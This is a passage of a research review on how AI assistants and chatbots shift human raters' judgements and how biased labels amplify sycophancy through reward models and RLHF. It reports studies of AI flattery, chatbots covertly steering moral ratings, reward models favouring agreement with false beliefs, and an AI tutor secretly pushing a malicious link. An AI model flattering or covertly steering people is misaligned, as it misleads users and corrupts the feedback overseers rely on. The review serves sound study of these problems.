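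The formula for an assistant's push accounts for this result quite well. Raising accuracy from 71.3% to 86% on the sentences the AI got right takes a push of about 0.9 towards the AI's verdict. The same push would cut accuracy from 61.5% to about 39% on the sentences it got wrong. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, the gain and the loss would each change overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points and cancel out. In the experiment, the package had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

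By the same arithmetic, a better assistant doesn't solve the problem. If the AI were right 90% of the time and everything else stayed the same, its suggestions would raise raters' accuracy from about 70% to about 81%. That would be an improvement, but the developer would do better to use the AI's verdicts alone. This fits a review of 106 earlier experiments, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the combination tended to beat both only where the people were the better judges.

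Quotations may avoid this trade-off because they can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who reads the source can disagree with the AI. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3% when quotation-assisted raters decided the uncertain sentences by majority vote and the AI decided the rest. It was 89.3% with unassisted raters in the same arrangement, and both results were better than the AI's alone.

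The bare verdict did not significantly harm raters when it was wrong, but the effect was close to significant, so the experiment doesn't show that bare verdicts are safe. Raters who saw two opposed arguments avoided over-reliance but gained nothing when the AI was right. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them ignored it.

In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing quotations together with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it significantly worse. A developer who tested an assistant on new raters and kept using it as they gained practice could end up with worse labels than the raters would have given alone.

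### Following a suggestion that is wrong

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested similar assistance on a wider range of questions, including reading comprehension, science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. For each question, raters saw the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The test covered 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low. When its main answer was wrong, raters adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

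These raters did no worse than people without help, even though that figure suggests over-reliance. On the questions the model got wrong, unassisted people were right 19.3% of the time and assisted people 24.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Some of those who took a suggestion were right, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. Most of the others would probably have been wrong without help too. On the questions the model got right, assistance raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%.

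AI suggestions can make people less accurate on some questions even when they improve accuracy on average. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions on which most unassisted people were right but most assisted people were wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Some involved humour, such as judging captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, where people may have had better instincts than the model. Others were tedious logic puzzles, where accepting a suggestion saved people from working through the steps. Only a few people answered each question, so some majorities would have flipped by chance.

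The researchers also had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answer most of them itself, pass the rest to a person, and assemble the final answer. This helped with long stories but failed on every transcript where the task was to spot deception. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, covering weeds, groundcover and how to deter cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Here the model, not a rater, gave the final answer, but an assistant that decides what a rater should look at could cause the same omission.

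People also differ in how readily they accept suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written all the values themselves to control which ones were wrong. Everyone saw suggestions, so the researchers could compare kinds of rater and kinds of task but couldn't test whether people would have done better alone.

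A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of the AI's errors, although they also rejected more correct values. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the difference. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those with more favourable views, which suggests that ordinary raters may tend to accept an AI's suggestions.

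In half the groups, anyone who rejected a value also had to type in the correct one. The extra work made these participants more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They let more errors through, which the paper's summary presents as a failure caused by extra effort, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

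Two other results suggest that raters may not reliably learn when to trust an assistant. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference to participants' later answers. Participants also caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required them to work out what a figure meant using the definitions in the instructions.

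### Reading both sides, or a list of faults

Recent experiments with debate have had more success than Jain and colleagues did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different one, and chose again. Each turn in the debate was at most 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

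Part of that rise may be a statistical artefact, because the group started below chance (50%), so even random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy. No comparison group simply answered twice. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and for a group that size 57.6% is compatible with guessing. Another group, which read debates before a group discussion, rose from 52% to 63%. Random changes would not explain that rise, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The discussion did not raise accuracy further, while a majority vote of people who had each read the debate gave 62.5%.

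Carro and colleagues also tested a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement and answered questions about it. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy 6.9% higher after a debate and 1.3% lower after a single adviser. But Carro's adviser argued for the wrong statement as often as for the right one, so a rater who always followed it would have been right half the time. Real assistants are usually right more often than that, so deferring to them is more sensible and harder to outperform.

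Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case. They told 192 people that a version of GPT-4 was correct most but not all of the time, and chose hard questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Before questioning the model, half the participants read its arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a one-point loss in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a three-point gain on those it got wrong.

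In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check the model's long answers online, and gave half the participants guidance from the model on how to check them. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. This qualifies the good result for quotations in the DeepMind experiments, because people with access to evidence can still be misled if they use it to confirm what they have already been told.

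Critiques have had mixed results too. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed that models could criticise their own outputs. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques can also report problems that don't exist, and a model pushed to find more real problems tends to invent more.

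*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a newer, very small test that illustrates how a shared critique might affect opinions. Four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average was 5.25 with the critique and 5.75 without it, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores was one point instead of five. The test covered only one paper and the two groups were different people, so the critique may not have caused the narrower range. If it did, anyone who saw only the assisted scores would not know that one expert disliked the paper and another thought it very good.

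### From facts and themes to preferences

None of these experiments asked people which of two chatbot replies they preferred. Carro's task comes closest because people chose between two options, but one statement was true and the other false, so Carro could say that people had corrected themselves. If the options had been two ways of breaking bad news, the same changes of answer would have shown only that the debate changed people's minds.

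If nobody had known which sentences in Jain's data were accurate, the researchers could still have found that raters moved towards the AI's verdict by about 0.9 in log-odds, but not that this helped on some sentences and harmed on others. Researchers studying matters of taste are always in that position. Schroeder's annotators found 15 more excerpts about data with GPT-4's help, and no further analysis of those labels can show whether that help made them better readers or just made their labels more like GPT-4's.

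A preference between two replies usually depends on both fact and taste. In the ibuprofen example, a pharmacist could confirm that the kidney warning is correct, but whether three hedged sentences are better than six confident paragraphs depends partly on what the rater wants from medical advice. The DeepMind result therefore applies to part of the judgement. Showing raters a quotation from a drug leaflet should help them judge whether the flat yes is correct, at least until they know enough not to need it. Tone has no equivalent of a drug leaflet, and an assistant that quotes the coldest sentence in a reply is selecting what to emphasise, even if it leaves the verdict to the rater.

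Raters' tendency to favour a suggested answer is the result most likely to carry over to preference labelling. It appeared among crowdworkers and policy experts, for both themes and facts, and a pre-highlighted "B is better" button would closely resemble Schroeder's highlighted tags. Beck's finding that acceptance varies with attitudes to AI probably carries over too, so an assistant would influence some raters' labels more than others'.

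Beck's result on effort depends more on the design of the screen. Raters can usually choose either A or B with a single click, so disagreeing with the assistant takes no extra effort. It would take more if the platform asked for a written reason only when a rater overruled the suggestion, a rule that a manager might well introduce to make raters more careful.

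## Experiments in which people talk with an AI before they judge

Raters have less to reject in a conversation than in a highlighted label, because the AI may never state a verdict. For example, it might ask what matters most in medical advice and spend three replies on thoroughness. The rater might then choose the more thorough answer, even though the AI never recommended it. Researchers have tested how far such conversations move people, using assistants that range from deliberately slanted to carefully neutral. Almost all of these experiments measured attitudes, moral judgements or values. None asked people to choose between two chatbot replies, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference labels.

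### Assistants that take a side

Autocomplete is about the simplest exchange a person can have with an AI. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI that finished their sentences and was set to favour one side. When a participant typed "In my view", for example, the AI might add that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the two experiments had over 2,500 participants, and those with the slanted AI ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without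 it. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

The newer experiments also found a shift among people who accepted none of the suggested text, so it did not depend on putting the AI's words into their essays. Reading an argument doesn't seem to explain the whole shift either, since Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) note in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that the interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text. Perhaps a suggestion has more influence while the writer is still working out what to say. An annotation platform that asked raters to justify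 their choices with autocomplete switched on would be close to this set-up.

Most participants didn't notice the slant. About three-quarters of those with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning participants before or after the task made no difference (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). On-screen warnings had also failed to protect the raters in DeepMind's fact-checking experiments.

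A chatbot that can reply to objections might influence people's judgments more than autocomplete does. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults recruited through advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating without disclosing this. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

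The persuasive chatbot was told to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach". To make a judgement stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm and the people affected. To make one more lenient, it raised the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure of the situation, and whether the damage was reversible. All of these considerations are reasonable, so the chatbot steered people mostly through which ones it raised.

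| Chatbot's aim | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None, unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Five minutes of conversation appeared to produce a change that lasted for two weeks and even grew a little, but some of that change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle of the scale when people answer again. Someone who gives the manager an 8 on a bad day, for example, will probably give a lower number on an ordinary one. The chatbot always pushed in the same direction as this drift, moving ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. The drift wouldn't show in the control row, because that row mixes high and low first ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and cancel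 out.

Teng and colleagues checked for the problem by splitting the control ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly between the first and second rating, so the chatbot's immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered held steady, so the gap between them narrowed. The paper treats this steadiness as evidence of lasting persuasion. Comparing how far these two sets of ratings had moved from their first values by the end would be more useful, but the paper doesn't report this.

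An unrelated chat is also a weak control because it gives people no reason to think about the scenario again. Discussing the manager's decision with anybody for five minutes might soften an extreme judgement. Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment. These ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the chat, but the overall difference from the control had disappeared two weeks later, which is some evidence against a deep change in values.

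Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. That may be right, but the researchers don't report asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to persuade them.

### The same facts in different moral terms

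Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to steer people through framing alone. Participants stated on an eight-point scale whether the United States should cut or raise its defence budget, exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, and answered again. All three chatbots gave accurate information about the budget, but one was neutral, one appealed to values that favour cutting it, and one appealed to values that favour raising it. Compared with the neutral group, people wanted lower spending after talking with the pro-cut chatbot and higher spending after talking with the pro-increase chatbot.

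Participants tended to shift toward the position of a chatbot whose values they shared, but when the values clashed, some reinforced their original positions. A third of conservatives did so in response to the pro-cut chatbot, as did over half of liberals in response to the pro-increase one. Wise and colleagues call this a backfire effect and note that it is rare in studies that correct people's factual errors.

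If raters react this way, a single β can't describe the assistant's effect. Suppose raters are evenly split between A and B, and a frame adds 1 to the log-odds of B for 70% of them but subtracts 1 for the other 30%. B's share rises from 50% to 59%, the same rise as if the frame had added 0.37 to everyone's log-odds. A developer who saw only the total would conclude that the assistant had a mild effect, even though it strongly moved every rater and drove the two groups apart.

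Wise and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and it covers a single issue. They recruited 514 people but analysed only 336, leaving out those who had connection errors, sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if similar people drop out of each. If the conservatives who most disliked the pro-cut chatbot gave up after three messages, those who remained would make it look more persuasive than it was. The chatbots may also have differed in more than framing. The pro-cut chatbot emphasised spending the money on education and healthcare instead, which someone thinking only about defence might not have considered.

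Factual claims can persuade people without making them better informed. Wise and colleagues cite a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models were most persuasive when instructed to include a lot of information. Some of the effects lasted for weeks. Greater persuasiveness could also come with lower accuracy. A rater given a dozen specific claims about two answers may have no practical way to check which are true.

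### Assistants told not to steer

Rahman and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, telling the assistant to stay neutral, in a study of 200 US adults. They preregistered the study, meaning they put their plan on record in advance. Each participant read three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time, and wrote advice to each poster. In one dilemma, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered part of a standard questionnaire about their own values.

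The AI appeared only in the second round, when 150 people discussed that round's dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, without being told which. The instructions named no values and told the model to act as a thinking partner, but not to recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same question about the main things worth weighing. The remaining 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. The researchers had built it from the three models' output, and it restated considerations already in the dilemma.

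The questionnaire describes a series of people and asks how similar the participant is to each, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues sorted the answers into personal values, such as independence and achievement, and social values, such as tradition and concern for others. They subtracted each participant's average answer, so that someone who gave high numbers throughout would not seem to prize everything, and then took the personal score minus the social score. The effect of a conversation is the difference between two changes:

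effect = (round 2 − round 1, with a conversation) − (round 2 − round 1, with the fixed text)

Conversation moved people towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The standardised effect sizes (d, the difference in standard deviations) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. All three groups started on the social side of zero and ended on the personal side. In the third round, everyone advised on a new dilemma without an AI, and the differences from the control group shrank to between −0.06 and 0.08, none of them significant.

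The shift came mainly from self-enhancement, a group of values that includes personal success. In the raw scores, people's reported concern for others barely changed. It looked lower only after the researchers subtracted a higher overall average.

The effect would have been hard to detect by other means. Participants rated their AI on seven measures, including trust, likeability and response quality, but these ratings did not significantly predict who had shifted. Participants' advice did not become more alike either, because each person reused words and ideas from a different conversation. A developer who checked whether raters' explanations were becoming more alike would therefore have missed the effect.

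It is unclear why the models all moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues suspect the models' own leanings, since earlier audits found that commercial models express the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy societies, but their experiment didn't test this explanation. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the exchange itself from the effects of extra time and new considerations. Participants in the conversation groups spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and a live model could raise new considerations, whereas the fixed text was designed to add none. A longer text with more ideas might have had some of the same effect.

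The researchers didn't score which course of action the advice favoured. People who had moved towards personal values may have told the poster to take the job, or they may have given the same advice as before for slightly different reasons. This is a large gap for reward learning, because a label records the choice but not the reasons for it.

All of these studies required people to use the AI. Brooksby and Morozova (2025), in *The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation*, registered an experiment in which half the subjects could choose to open an AI chat window while making decisions for real money. The tasks were pricing lotteries, choosing between payments now and later, and deciding how much to share with another person. According to the registry abstract, providing the AI did not substantially change the outcomes, but using it made a noticeable difference in tasks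 that people found less intuitive and in those where the AI could suggest a particular number. The effect of a suggested number would fit the old betting experiments, in which people who had to name a price started from the amount they could win, since an AI that works out the average payout gives them another number to start from.

But the abstract is very weak evidence that assistants leave preferences unchanged. Brooksby and Morozova last updated it the day before the experiment's listed start date, and the registry entry contains no numerical results, so the wording may reflect a pilot or an expectation. The planned groups are also small, with 64 people in each for the risk tasks. The experiment has a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, but it would miss a shift of 0.37, like Gemini's, almost half the time. If only half the subjects opened the chat and those who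 did shifted by 0.5, the average shift would be 0.25, and the experiment would miss it about 70% of the time.

### Flattery that people rate highly

In the experiments so far, the AI changed what people thought about some outside matter. What they then think of the AI is just as important for reward learning. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published under the same title in *Science* (2026), with three experiments and 2,405 participants in all. They first examined how common sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery, is in AI. Across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did.

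One experiment used four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Human readers had decided that each poster was in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed. Each of the 804 participants imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the human readers. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as the opposite for the rest.

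| Difference between the flattering and the critical AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right (scale of 1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People who had talked with the flattering AI were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, and they called it objective and fair about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor a statement that the reply came from an AI changed these effects. The researchers found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which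 may partly explain its influence.

Neither experiment included a neutral AI for comparison, so the one-point difference among people discussing their own conflicts could have arisen because flattery made them feel more justified, because criticism made them feel less justified, or both. Criticism also wasn't necessarily more accurate than flattery. The researchers deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous disputes, and nobody had established who was at fault, so a model instructed to find the user's actions unjustified must sometimes have been unfair. The imagined conflicts are better in this respect because outside readers had at least judged them.

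Even so, the combination of the two effects is a serious problem for anyone who trains on user feedback. Carroll and colleagues warned that people rate a reply only after it may have changed their view. Someone who now feels sure they were right will naturally think the AI that agreed with them gave good advice. Training on high ratings would therefore reward both the pleasant tone and the change of mind, and the ratings alone can't show how much each contributed.

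The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the live experiment, the flattering AI scored 0.46 points higher for quality than the critical AI, and the reported margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 for individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick one user of each AI at random, the flattering AI would get the higher score about 59% of the time. That corresponds to a reward margin of roughly 0.37. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting odds, policy training would then favour flattery by about 40 to 1. Real users comparing two replies side by side might recognise the flattery or like it even more, so this estimate only shows that a modest difference in ratings could have a large effect.

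Cheng and colleagues describe two more ways the problem could reinforce itself. People return more often to an AI that flatters them, which gives it more chances to influence them, and developers have little commercial reason to remove a trait that users like. Having someone else judge the conversation may not prevent this, because people in the imagined conflicts rated the flattering replies more highly even when the quarrel was a stranger's. But the researchers had asked them to imagine being that stranger, which an annotator wouldn't normally do.

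### From a changed attitude to a changed label

These studies used different scales, so one way to compare their effects is to express each as a share of its scale's full range.

| Experiment | Compared with | Immediate shift as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, slanted autocomplete | Writing without an AI | About 12% |
| Teng and colleagues, more lenient | The person's own first rating | 6% |
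| Teng and colleagues, stricter | The person's own first rating | 16% |
| Rahman and colleagues, neutral thinking partner | Reading a fixed text | 3–4% |
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflict | An AI arguing the opposite | 17% |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflict | An AI arguing the opposite | 34% |

The neutral assistant had the smallest effect, but the order of the others depends a good deal on the comparison groups. An experiment that compares two assistants pushing people in opposite directions will find about twice the effect of one that compares a single assistant with none. If flattery and criticism had equal and opposite effects on people discussing their own conflicts, each accounted for only about 9% of the scale. The type of question also matters. Rahman's participants described their general values, which usually change slowly over years, so even a small shift may be surprising.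 In standard deviations, the shift was similar to those researchers have produced by deliberately trying to change people's values.

Estimates of how long the effects last differ more, from less than one task in Rahman's study to at least two weeks in Teng's. Teng and colleagues note that in earlier research, people's conformity to the opinions of others faded within about three days. They suggest that a chatbot may be more persuasive because it can tailor its arguments. A simpler explanation for some of the difference between the two studies is that Teng's participants rated the same eight scenarios each time and could remember the arguments or their own last answers, while Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and new questions in the final round. Regression to the mean may also account for some of Teng's two-week figure.

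Even a very brief effect can change a preference label, because a rater usually chooses straight after reading or talking, when the assistant's influence is likely to be strongest. The platform stores that label permanently, though the rater's priorities may return to normal by the next task. If Rahman's result carries over to preference labeling, a single chat at the start of a session might affect only the first few labels, while a fresh chat before every pair could affect them all.

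People's attitudes can also shift without changing their choices. In Teng's experiment, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 for scenarios that the chatbot made people judge more strictly, and fell from 7.48 to 6.98 for those it made them judge more leniently. Neither average crossed the midpoint of 5. If the researchers had asked only whether each act was more immoral than not, many participants would probably have given the same answer before and after. Similarly, a rater who strongly prefers the cautious ibuprofen answer may prefer it a little less after a chat about thoroughness, but would still choose it.

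## Training experiments with altered or influenced feedback

Training experiments start from the answers people give, which is where the experiments with suggestions and conversations ended. In some, researchers change the labels and measure what the reward model and the policy learn from them. In others, the model being trained influences whoever supplies the feedback.

### Swapping labels at random

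Wu, who ran the choice-swap study, also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. In each run, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a randomly selected 0 to 50% of the pairs. Wu did this with two models: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. Wu then tested every trained model on 8,552 separate pairs that kept their original labels.

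Wu used three main measures. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen reply higher. The mean margin is the average difference between the chosen reply's score and the other reply's score. The flip rate is the share of pairs that the model ranks differently from a model trained without swaps. For DeBERTa, accuracy started at about 67%.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts flipped |
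|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The margin fell much faster than the accuracy. It halved once Wu had swapped 16.3% of the labels used to train DeBERTa and 32.6% of those used to train Gemma. Wu concludes that a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss serious damage. Statistical tests detected even the 10% swaps, but they require several trained models or one known to be clean.

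The Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this pattern. If a share p of raters prefers A and a share s of the labels is swapped at random, A's new share is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. For the ibuprofen pair, swapping 30% of the labels lowers A's share from 62% to 55% and the margin from 0.50 to 0.20. Small margins shrink to about 1 − 2s of their original size, so they halve at a swap rate of 25%, and larger margins halve at lower rates. But A stays ahead at any swap rate below 50%. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so it should hold up fairly well, and a developer could partly make up for smaller margins by lowering the KL coefficient.

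The flips are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the fall in accuracy and the flip rate together imply that about 6% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancel out, so most of them don't show up in the accuracy figure. Some of the flips would probably occur between any two training runs, though. The correlation between scores and reply length also rose, from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

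### Close calls and best-of-N selection

In another test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by the size of their margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact and flipped 23% of DeBERTa's judgments. When the pairs with the smallest margins were swapped instead, the signal was nearly destroyed in both models and 40% of DeBERTa's judgments flipped, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random.

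Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. The size of the effect is still surprising, because all the clearest labels remained correct, and a reversed label on a clear pair should differ most from the model's prediction and so change its scores most. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures. If the result holds, it matters a good deal for assisted labels, because an assistant changes close calls most.

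Wu also tested whether damaged reward models choose worse replies, using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu did this for 200 prompts with up to 64 replies each, then rescored the chosen replies with a clean reward model, trained on unswapped labels. Selecting with the clean model raised this clean score by 0.335. Selecting with a model trained with half the labels swapped raised it by essentially nothing, so it was no better than picking a reply at random, even though the damaged model's own score for the chosen reply kept rising as N grew.

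That rise would mislead a developer who had no clean model for comparison, but it doesn't depend on corrupted labels. The highest of 64 scores will usually be greater than the highest of four, even if the scores are random. The evidence of damage is the fall in the clean score. The clean model was itself trained on imperfect labels, since Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original ones are noise. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and commercial reward models are much larger than these two.

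### Why an assistant is not like random noise

Random label swaps are an imperfect substitute for an assistant's influence because they don't consistently favor one answer. In the ibuprofen example, the assistant lowered A's share from 62% to 38%, so about 24 in every 100 labels changed from A to B. If a developer instead swapped 24% of the labels at random, some would change from A to B and others from B to A. A would still lead with 56% of the vote and a margin of about 0.26, whereas the assistant put B ahead with the same number of changed labels.

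Random swaps are also unrelated to the content of the replies, so they mostly weaken what the reward model learns. An assistant that consistently favoured completeness would instead teach the reward model to favour it too.

Finally, Wu tested the models on the original labels. Labels from assisted raters would have the same bias as the training data, so accuracy on them might not fall at all. Wu's experiment probably understates how hard an assistant's influence would be to notice, and it can't show how large that influence is.

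### A leaning with a direction: agreement with the user

The best-studied directional bias in preference data favors responses that agree with the user. It usually comes from the raters, not from an AI that assists them, but it shows what can happen when labels consistently favor one kind of response.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic model to predict the raters' choices from these features alone. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, roughly as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made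 a reply more likely to be chosen.

No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning a comparison by more than about 6 percentage points, though policy training can magnify even an effect that small. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to select replies, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, presumably because the model also rewarded other qualities.

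A user may be right, so agreement isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared three datasets. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user than the other reply did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

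| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In every dataset, the two replies most often agreed with the user to the same degree. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the case that raters simply like flattery. But a reward model can still learn to favor agreement from many examples where the user's claim is valid, and then reward it when the user is wrong. The differences between datasets also suggest that the way developers collect labels affects how strongly those labels favor agreement. The datasets contain different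 prompts and replies, so comparing them can't show which part of the procedure is responsible.

### How a small leaning grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out how policy training amplifies such a leaning once the reward model has learned it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model sometimes endorses it and sometimes corrects it. In the notation used here, with λ for the KL coefficient, the ideal trained policy satisfies:

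odds of endorsing after training = starting odds × (M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's endorsing replies, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

Suppose raters prefer endorsement by only 52.5% to 47.5%, a margin of 0.10, and every endorsing reply has that same advantage. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, or about 2.7. A starting model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time would then endorse it 40% of the time, while one that endorsed it 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%. A starting model that confidently corrects the user therefore offers some protection against biased labels, at least when the bias is small.

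Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor supporting the user over being accurate. They took factual questions and added a mistaken guess or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the replies. The accurate replies scored higher on average on most prompts, but the supportive replies scored higher on roughly 30–40%.

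The researchers then used best-of-N selection on replies from a different language model. Larger values of N made the winning reply more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less likely to on the other prompts. This supports the prediction that behaviour shifts in the direction the rewards lean. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the two sets of replies may have differed in tone as well as agreement. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging style would seem to favour false beliefs in this test.

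Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief:

penalty = λ × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if M₁ is not larger than M₀

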